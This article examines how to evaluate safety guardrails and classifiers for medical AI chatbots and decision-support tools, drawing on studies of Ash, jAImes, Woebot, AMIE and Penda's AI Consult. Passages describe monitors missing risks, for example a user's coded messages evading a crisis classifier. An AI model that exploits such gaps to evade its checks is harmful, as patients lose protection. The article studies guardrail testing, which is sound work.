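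Of the 30 released answers examined, five (16.7%) were potentially harmful, with a 95% interval from 7.3% to 33.6%. They included a misread laboratory result, a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug. The guardrail had released about 2,876 of the 2,935 answers in this test. If the 30 were typical, around 480 of all the released answers were potentially harmful, with a 95% interval from about 210 to 970.

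The projection is rough. The researchers stratified the sample by verdict, but the preprint's main text doesn't explain how they picked cases within each group. The 2,935 scenarios also came from only 645 patient encounters, so one difficult patient could account for several errors. Even at the low end of the interval, the potentially harmful answers that the guardrail released would still far outnumber the 59 or so answers it withheld.

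The physician rated none of the 20 deferral messages as potentially harmful, but never saw the model's original answers. The ratings therefore don't show whether the answers the guardrail blocked were safe or dangerous. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't be used to compare the guardrail's verdicts with a clinician's.

Nobody can calculate the guardrail's positive predictive value or sensitivity without the original drafts. About a quarter of the model's answers broke a rule without the guardrail, but the guardrail withheld only 2% of answers, mostly because repairs succeeded. No clinician judged whether the repaired answers had been dangerous as drafts, or whether the repairs removed a danger.

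The review also relied on one physician. Wu and colleagues call the review exploratory and note that agreement is often poor even among trained experts. A single unusual reviewer can badly distort a result, as one of the physicians in Afrasyab's study would have done if working alone. With 30 cases, changing one rating moves the harmful share by more than three percentage points.

The reviewer wasn't told the guardrail's verdicts, but a deferral message makes the verdict fairly obvious. A better design would give at least two clinicians the original drafts of blocked, repaired and released answers, shuffled together and without labels. They could then judge the replacement messages in a separate step.

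### Twenty thousand conversations with Ash

When problems are rare, a random sample contains few of them, so researchers often use another model to choose the cases that clinicians will read. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used this method in an audit of Ash, the mental-health chatbot with a two-stage classifier, to find out how often the classifier missed users who mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

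The classifier reads only the user's messages, not Ash's replies. Its first stage converts each message into numbers that represent its meaning and flags anything that could indicate a risk. The developers tuned this stage to miss as little as possible, accepting more false alarms. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages to filter out the false alarms. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person, and the system monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

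This guardrail adds help to the conversation without withholding advice, but estimating what it misses poses the same problem. The chat model is a second safeguard because its developers trained it to recognise a crisis and recommend a helpline itself.

Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share them. A separate language-model judge assessed each conversation four times. If the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not detected, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement.

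| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times out of four that the judge had to flag a conversation | At least 1 | At least 3 | |
| Conversations that met this criterion | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as missed by the classifier | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources from Ash either | 3 | 0 | 3 |

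If all 456 detections were correct, 536 of the flagged conversations contained a real risk, and the classifier caught 85% of them. This is the highest sensitivity that the counts allow for those conversations. The psychologists reviewed only the classifier's 344 apparent misses and found no risk in 264 of them, so the judge raised many false alarms. Nobody confirmed the 456 detections. They are probably more reliable because two systems agreed on them, but if a tenth were false alarms, the sensitivity would be 84%, and if half were, it would be 74%.

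The sensitivity across all 20,000 conversations may be lower because the classifier and the judge could both have missed the same users. The judge did not flag 19,200 conversations under the criteria. If one in 200 of these contained a risk that the classifier also missed, there would be 96 more misses and the sensitivity would fall to 72% at most. The classifier may also have caught real cases that the judge overlooked, which would raise the sensitivity, but the preprint does not report how many. The 85% figure is therefore a strict ceiling only for the conversations that the judge flagged.

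Some users plausibly got past both. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who set up a private code in which shapes and symbols referred to self-harm and colours to levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chat model recognised the meaning and offered crisis resources. A judge might miss a more obscure code. A random sample of conversations that neither system had flagged would have given some idea of how often this happens.

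The same calculation gives 87% for September and 82% for December, but the two figures are hard to compare because the criterion changed. A conversation needed only one flag from the judge to qualify for review in September, and three in December. The stricter criterion saved the psychologists work, since they confirmed 51% of the cases they reviewed in December, compared with 16% in September. It also meant that they never saw December conversations with only one or two flags. A breakdown of September's 45 misses by number of flags would have shown roughly how many the December review left out, but the preprint's main text doesn't include one.

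The chat model provided crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed, which is encouraging evidence for layered safeguards. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user made an ambiguous reference to "SH" at the end. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no helpline. In the third, Ash calmed the user without offering resources, though the user had received them a week earlier. Stamatis and colleagues regard these as edge cases rather than true misses, although they meet the study's own definition of a failure.

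The reported overall failure rate, described as a lower bound, is 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. Excluding the 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk raises it to 3 of 536, or 0.56%. Both figures are low and leave out any failures in the 19,200 conversations that no clinician read.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. That doesn't invalidate the counts, which the paper reports in enough detail for others to recalculate. But a developer auditing its own product has good reason to set the judge's criterion before the first batch and use the same one for the second.

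### A second look at the "good" conversations

A study of jAImes, a chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease for the public in Germany, includes the sample that the Ash audit lacked. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) analysed all 2,035 conversations from 129 days of use. A separate language model rated each conversation as good, partially adequate or inadequate, and recommended some for human review. It ran once, after the 129 days had ended, so unlike a guardrail it could not block any of the chatbot's answers.

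The model flagged 212 conversations. Another 12 were reviewed only because users had given negative feedback. A first reviewer set aside those with no more than minor gaps in information and sent 45 to two neurologists, who confirmed five critical problems.

Three of the five involved suicidal thoughts. In two of these, the chatbot gave emergency contacts but did not follow its crisis protocol closely enough. In the third, someone wrote about suicidal thoughts shortly after a Parkinson's diagnosis and received no crisis contacts. Nobody was monitoring the conversations live, and because the service is anonymous, nobody could contact the person afterwards.

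Five problems in 2,035 conversations is a rate of 0.25%. Lange and colleagues also gave the neurologists a random sample of 100 of the 1,803 conversations rated good. Four of the 100 contained critical errors, a rate of 4% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). At that rate, about 72 of the 1,803 conversations would contain critical errors, with an interval of 29 to 177.

Lange and colleagues warn against adding the two sets of results together, because they come from different samples. The neurologists also read all 100 random cases but only those flagged cases that the first reviewer had forwarded to them. The sensitivity of the automated rating therefore can't be stated exactly. Review of the flagged cases found five critical problems, but the flags probably missed several times as many.

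The four errors found in the random sample all concerned drugs. For example, the chatbot unsuitably recommended memantine for dementia in Parkinson's disease, and in another conversation it misidentified a levodopa and carbidopa preparation as selegiline. Only one of the five flagged problems was a factual error, and it concerned a clinical trial. A model that rates conversations can readily detect an explicit mention of suicide, but it may miss that a fluent answer names the wrong drug.

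The random sample of 100 contained no failures to respond to a crisis, although the flagged cases included some. Such failures were too rare for a sample of that size to find reliably. A hospital therefore needs flags to catch rare emergencies and random samples to find errors that the flags miss.

The developer of jAImes and the president of the foundation that runs it co-wrote the paper, but neither judged the conversations. The two neurologists who did had no ties to either organisation. Each rated half of the random sample, and they discussed only the borderline cases, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed.

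### When nobody intervenes

Some evaluations report no interventions. In the Boston study of AMIE, the supervising physicians did not have to stop any of the 100 chats. Brodeur and colleagues describe this as evidence that such a system can be safe for most urgent care complaints.

A small study can record zero events even when the true rate is well above zero. If each chat has a probability *p* of needing a stop, the probability that *n* chats in a row need none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a true rate of 3%, 100 chats would produce a clean record like this one about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), and a higher rate would do so less often. By the rule of three, if an event never occurs in *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% interval for its rate is about 3/*n*.

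| Cases without an event | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug side effects. About 38 of the patients in Brodeur and colleagues' analysis gave their age as 50 or over, so the bound for that group is about 8%. Halfway through the study, after 50 chats, the researchers switched the underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. The bound of 3% assumes that the two versions are equally safe, and the bound for either one alone is about 6%.

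*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for events when they report none. Physicians supervised the AI very closely in the AMIE study, but the count covered only the times they stopped it. They could leave any mistake that wasn't urgent until they spoke to the patient afterwards.

The physicians spoke to patients three times, during or at the end of the chat. They did so once to ask about symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct the chatbot, which had described a past operation as upcoming. None of these counted as a stop. In one of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had read the chat or its summary before the appointment, the clinician rated this preparation as somewhat harmful.

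The bound also applies only to patients like those in the study. The researchers excluded people with known pregnancies or mental health complaints, and clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues note that nobody in the study went on to emergency care, so the chatbot's handling of real emergencies remains untested.

Two of the 114 patients who began a chat had to leave the study because the conversation turned to an excluded topic, pregnancy or mental health, that was not the reason recorded for their appointment. A clinic that used the system routinely could expect more such patients. Participants also knew that a physician was watching, which probably discouraged them from challenging the chatbot with claims they had found online, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge. Such challenges can change how safe a model's answers are.

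The bound is weaker still if the supervisor or guardrail misses some dangers. If the physicians would have stopped only half of the chats that called for it, a 3% limit on stops becomes a 6% limit on chats that should have been stopped. Similarly, a guardrail that has blocked nothing in 1,000 recommendations probably has an intervention rate below 0.3%, but if its sensitivity is only 10%, up to 3% of the recommendations could be unsafe. If the guardrail was switched off, the absence of blocks places no limit on the share of unsafe recommendations.

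The rule also applies to reviews of released recommendations. If the clinicians in the invented month had found nothing unsafe among the 400 releases, the upper bound would have been 0.75%, or about 70 of the 9,400. That is more than the 47 they estimated after finding two. To show that fewer than one release in 1,000 is unsafe, they would have to review about 3,000 and find none unsafe, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each.

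## Testing whether the guardrail makes care safer

Reviewing released recommendations shows how many unsafe ones a guardrail lets through, but not whether patients fare better with the guardrail. That also depends on what doctors do with the advice and how long each block delays treatment. A hospital can investigate this with four kinds of test. From weakest to strongest, it can run the guardrail on known unsafe cases, run it on real cases in shadow mode (logging what it would block without blocking anything), compare care with and without it, or follow patients in a trial. The stronger tests cost more and take longer.

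### Known unsafe cases

In a known-case test, clinicians collect recommendations they agree are unsafe, and the hospital counts how many the guardrail stops. This estimates sensitivity directly. The cases can come from past incidents or reviews of released advice. Clinicians can also create them by putting an error into sound advice, for example by changing enoxaparin "once a day" to "twice a day" for a patient with failing kidneys.

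If the guardrail stops all 300 unsafe recommendations in a test, the rule of three, applied to misses, gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 99% on its sensitivity. A guardrail with 99% sensitivity would stop all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A single miss would lower the bound to 98.4%.

The bound holds only for cases like those in the test. If 270 of the 300 are dosing errors and 30 are omissions, the perfect score gives a lower bound of only 90% for omissions. Near-copies of a case add little information. Wu and colleagues had a language model expand ten expert-written cases of each kind of harm into 25. Catching 25 of 25 independent cases would give a lower bound of 89%, but if a guardrail treats every variant like its original, the test effectively has only ten cases and the bound is 74%.

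Errors that clinicians invent for a test may also be easier to catch than a model's own errors, which often come with a persuasive explanation, so the test should include unsafe drafts that the model wrote. Developers should not see all of the cases, or they may tune the guardrail to pass the test without improving it on other cases.

The test also needs safe cases to measure the false-positive rate. The most useful safe cases closely resemble the unsafe ones. For example, a safe case could recommend 80 mg of enoxaparin twice a day for an 80 kg patient with healthy kidneys. If the guardrail uses a language-model judge, the hospital should run each case several times, since the verdict may vary.

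If writing and checking a case takes 15 minutes of clinicians' time, 300 cases take 75 hours. The hospital can then rerun them with little extra work whenever something changes. But the test can't measure how often the model makes such errors in practice. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* reports a similar warning from the US regulator that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world settings.

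### 2,207 clean messages from Woebot

A perfect score can reveal little about a guardrail that wasn't tested on known unsafe outputs. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week randomized trial of Woebot, a mental health chatbot. Of the 160 adults, 81 used a version that included text from OpenAI language models and 79 used a version with only prewritten rules.

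The generative version checked both users' messages and the model's output. If a message suggested that users might harm themselves or others, one classifier kept it from the language model and offered the user helplines. Another classifier redirected off-topic messages. Microsoft's content filter checked the output for harmful text, and a program checked its format and searched it for banned words. The prompt also told the model not to diagnose or give medical advice.

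Before the trial, testers used the app while posing as 42 invented people and saw no violations. After the trial, two members of the study team reviewed each of the 2,207 generated texts that participants had received. All of them passed, which Campellone and colleagues report as a guardrail success rate of 100%.

That figure describes the whole system. The paper doesn't report how many texts the output checks blocked, so their contribution is unclear. The model may have written only the 2,207 acceptable texts, or it may also have written hundreds of bad ones that the checks removed. The reviewers also looked only for the faults they had defined in advance. When one user mentioned being hungover, the chatbot replied that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". Campellone and colleagues considered the reply undesirable, but it passed.

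The paper reports that the input classifier that looked for risk flagged at least one message from 20 of the 81 people with the generative version and from 13 of the 78 with the other. (The table lists two people in the generative group with two flags each, but there would have to be five for the rows to add up to 81 and the stated 6% to be right.) Nobody reports checking these flags or looking for messages that the classifier missed, so the counts can't be used to estimate its accuracy.

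The randomized comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the guardrails, because only one of the two versions used a language model. Campellone and colleagues suggest a "dismantling study" that would measure the effect of each layer. Researchers could run it offline on stored messages, so that no user would receive an unchecked reply.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the guardrail checks real recommendations and logs its verdicts, but the doctor receives every recommendation as if there were no guardrail. The hospital learns how often the guardrail would intervene in its own patients' care and can estimate how much work that would create. If clinicians review random samples of both flagged and unflagged recommendations, the hospital can also estimate the guardrail's sensitivity and false-positive rate on real cases.

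In shadow mode, the hospital can also measure how often doctors follow flagged recommendations by comparing each one with the order that the doctor wrote. A log of blocks cannot provide this figure, because once a guardrail has blocked a recommendation, nobody can observe whether the doctor would have followed it. The earlier estimate of harms averted assumed that doctors would act on 40% of unsafe recommendations.

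Testing in shadow mode mainly requires clinicians' time for the reviews. Its main limitation is that doctors don't see the guardrail's verdicts or repairs, so the hospital can't learn how they would react. For example, they might tire of false alarms, rephrase blocked questions or have to wait for a pharmacist. A guardrail can therefore do well in shadow mode and still disrupt care when the hospital turns it on.

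The term can also refer to a different arrangement. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes "shadow deployment", in which staff record an AI system's outputs but keep them out of patient care. This hides the AI's advice as well as any check on it, so unsafe advice can't affect treatment. When only the guardrail is in shadow mode, the advice still reaches the doctor.

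### AI Consult: the same clinics with and without alerts

Comparing care with and without a check includes the effects of how people react to the check. One of the largest such comparisons comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' decisions, not an AI's recommendations, so the results don't estimate the benefit of a guardrail on an AI, but the same study design would suit a test of one.

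Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. When a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads what is there and returns one of three colours:

- **Green** means no concerns, and the clinician sees a tick.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to read.
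- **Red** means a safety-critical problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up but can then continue without changing anything.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The analysis covers 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without it. (These add up to 39,579, but the abstract gives 39,849.) For the clinicians without it, the tool ran in shadow mode, which computed and logged every alert but displayed none.

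A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each came from. The error rates below are for the main period, from 1 March, and follow from the published relative reductions and numbers needed to treat:

| Type of error | Visits without alerts | Visits with alerts | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
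| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The physicians judged only what the clinicians had written down. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect fuller notes. The physicians' agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only fair. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

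The reduction depended on more than the software. In February, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, and the confidence interval included zero. Penda had not yet begun coaching clinicians or showing them how their responses to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. Penda also found that the system had slowed down under real use, so feedback arrived too late. Testing the model on known cases would not have revealed either problem.

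With AI Consult, the share of visits in which the first check of any section was red fell from 45% to 35%. In the shadow group, whose alerts were hidden from clinicians, the share stayed at 45% to 50%. The likely cause of the fall is therefore a change in what the clinicians who saw alerts did or wrote, rather than easier patients or a less sensitive check. Part of the change may be that they learned which wording avoided a red result.

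A final green check does not prove that care was safe. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment check and in 34% of those that ended with a green one. For tests ordered, error rates were similar across the colours, at 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green.

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had responses for fewer than 40% of visits. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

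### Letting a flagged recommendation through

Shadow mode creates an ethical problem because the hospital has a warning that it doesn't pass on. During the Penda study, a young adult in the comparison group died after a visit for chest pain with a fast heart rate. AI Consult had logged several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. Penda's reviewers concluded that the alerts might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them.

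The case for hiding the alerts is that nobody yet knew whether displaying them would help. Most of a guardrail's flags may be false alarms, and acting on all of them could delay good treatment. Patients whose clinicians saw no alerts also received the care they would have had without the tool. A Kenyan ethics committee approved the study and did not require separate consent from patients. Displaying alerts does not guarantee safety. In the early weeks, when the pop-ups did not appear reliably, an infant in the AI Consult group died after red alerts had recommended oxygen.

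This defence is weaker for a guardrail on an AI's advice. In Nairobi, the hidden alerts concerned decisions that clinicians had made themselves. If a hospital runs the guardrail in shadow mode but still shows doctors the AI's advice, the hospital's own system supplies the unsafe recommendation, and a doctor might not have made that mistake without it.

There are several ways to reduce the risk, each with a cost to the test:

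- **Act on the clearest dangers.** The guardrail can still block advice for the wrong patient or a dose far above the maximum. The test then measures its effect only on the less certain cases.
- **Have a pharmacist read the hidden flags promptly.** The pharmacist can phone the doctor about a real danger, but each call changes the care that the hospital is trying to measure.
- **Keep the AI's advice hidden too.** Doctors treat patients as usual while the hospital tests both the model and the guardrail. This protects patients from the AI's mistakes but can't show how doctors respond to its advice.
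- **Introduce the guardrail ward by ward in random order.** Every ward gets it eventually, and the wards still waiting provide the comparison. Their patients remain unprotected in the meantime unless the AI system also waits.

The most defensible way to start testing a new AI system is to hide its advice. After that, comparing two versions of the guardrail is easier to justify than comparing a guardrail with none, because every patient has some protection.

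### Trials that follow patients

A later trial of AI Consult measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which came out in June 2026, covers 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinicians to use AI Consult and disabled it for the other 51. The paper reports no hidden alerts from the control group for comparison.

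The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering an adverse event. Research assistants phoned the patients, and physicians judged the reported events. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment presumably reversed the direction of the difference because clinics contributed very uneven numbers to the two groups. At one clinic, 329 of the 353 patients were in the AI Consult group. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

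The same trial found better records. The odds that reviewers rated a treatment plan as appropriate were about 70% higher with AI Consult. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) leads with that result, which is a fair summary of the ratings, but the trial found no clear benefit for patients.

Individual successes are consistent with this. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri credited the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. The tool may well have helped that child greatly, even if such cases were too rare to affect the average over two weeks.

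Another possible reason is that clinicians often followed the advice only in part. In the 1,000 encounters with red alerts that experts reviewed, clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 and partly in 573.

The trial was also too small to show whether the tool prevents serious harm. Fourteen patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or went to hospital. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would require more than 100,000 patients. The abstract calls the tool safe, but the discussion rightly warns against treating the lack of an observed difference as proof of equal safety.

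Testing a guardrail on an AI's advice could require a far larger trial. In the earlier hypothetical system, 1% of recommendations are unsafe, doctors act on 40% of those, and 5% of those actions cause harm. If each patient gets one recommendation, that comes to 0.2 harms per 1,000 patients without a guardrail. A guardrail with 90% sensitivity would prevent 0.18 of them. If another 2% of patients did badly for unrelated reasons, a trial would need about 9.5 million patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

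Counting unsafe orders instead of injuries makes the trial feasible. Doctors would act on four unsafe recommendations per 1,000 patients without the guardrail and 0.4 with it. About 2,700 patients in each group would be enough to detect this difference if reviewers judged every order correctly and doctors placed no unsafe orders of their own. A real trial would need more patients. The result would show that the guardrail keeps unsafe advice out of treatment. The hospital would still need other evidence on how often unsafe orders injure patients and how often false alarms injure them.

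### Matching evidence to claims

One test can rarely show that a system is safe enough, so a hospital needs a way to combine the results of several. It can do this with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and links each to evidence. It also includes the assumptions and the reasons someone might doubt them.

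The main claim for the enoxaparin system might be that fewer than one in 1,000 recommendations to hospital doctors about anticoagulant doses for adults are both unsafe and released. Suppose reviews show that at most 2% of the model's drafts are unsafe, and tests on known cases show that the guardrail stops at least 96% of such errors. Then at most 0.08% of recommendations would be unsafe and released, which supports the claim.

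That argument assumes that the test cases resemble the model's real errors. If they don't, the 96% is irrelevant, so the safety case should also include a review of released recommendations. It should state what happens when the laboratory feed fails. It should not cover use in children or answers to patients' own questions, because nobody has tested those uses.

Different claims need different evidence:

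| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The check runs | Logged verdicts that match an independent count of calls, and regular test cases that it must stop | A setting that says "on" |
| It catches dosing errors | Known unsafe doses of each important kind that developers have not seen | The number of doses it blocked |
| It seldom stops good advice | Clinicians' judgments of safe cases from the hospital's own patients | A low block rate |
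| Few unsafe recommendations get through | Independent review of a random sample of releases | A lack of complaints |
| Doctors act on less unsafe advice | A randomized comparison with blinded review of their orders | Doctors' opinions of the tool |
| Patients are safer | A trial or a very large controlled comparison that measures injuries, including those from delay | Any of the above alone |

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, makes a similar distinction between the first two claims by requiring manufacturers to verify that a risk control is in place and, separately, that it is effective. They must also consider whether the control introduces new risks, which for a guardrail include delaying care and blocking good advice.

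US policy on generative AI is much less settled. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with comments due by 19 October. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes non-clinical benchmarks followed, where needed, by tests in more realistic settings. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with such testing, lists five of these tests: retrospective evaluation on real inputs, shadow deployment, actors playing patients, clinicians' judgments of real cases, and prospective studies.

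Several of the proposed benchmarks would suit testing a guardrail. According to Innolitics, they cover dosing by weight and kidney function, and count missed emergencies, unnecessary referrals to emergency care and excessive refusals as failures. A guardrail that replaced every difficult answer with "consult your doctor" would therefore do badly.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA would ask for more evidence for riskier uses, but that its discussion paper doesn't specify how much. Lenz (2026) adds in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper doesn't discuss how manufacturers should derive the requirements behind their pass marks. For now, hospitals have to choose their own limits, and they should do so before they see the results.

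### When old evidence lapses

Test results apply to a particular combination of model, guardrail, prompts, data and users. A change to any of these can make some of the evidence out of date:

- **A revised fixed rule.** The hospital can rerun the known cases and stored recommendations. Evidence about the unchanged rules still holds if the new rule doesn't interact with them.
- **A new judge model, prompt or threshold.** The old sensitivity and false-positive rate no longer apply, even if the written criteria are the same.
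- **A new main model.** The guardrail's code is unchanged, but the errors it has to catch may be different. A dose rule that looks for "80 mg twice a day" could miss "1 mg/kg every 12 hours". The hospital needs fresh unsafe drafts from the new model and a new estimate of the base rate.
- **New patients, users or guidelines.** Reviews of past releases may no longer be representative, and a new guideline can change which of the known cases are unsafe.

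When a guardrail changes, the hospital can run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one. If the two versions disagree on 150 of 10,000 recommendations, clinicians can read just those 150 to find out which version is better. At five minutes each, this takes 12.5 hours. The comparison won't reveal dangers that both versions miss, so the hospital has to continue its random reviews of released recommendations.

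The company that supplies the underlying model sometimes changes it, and the hospital may not know. The FDA paper asks how device manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. Innolitics favours rerunning tests every night. If an update lowered the guardrail's sensitivity from nearly 100% to 95%, the guardrail would miss about 15 of 300 known cases in a rerun. But the rerun wouldn't detect a decline limited to errors that the 300 cases don't include.

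Nobody can repeat a trial with thousands of patients after every model update. The AI Consult trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its results were published almost a year after the last patient enrolled. Its researchers describe the results as a benchmark for that time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. The figures for the quality of the advice will probably become outdated first. The finding that clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the advice behind red alerts may last longer, because it also depends on their workload, training and trust.
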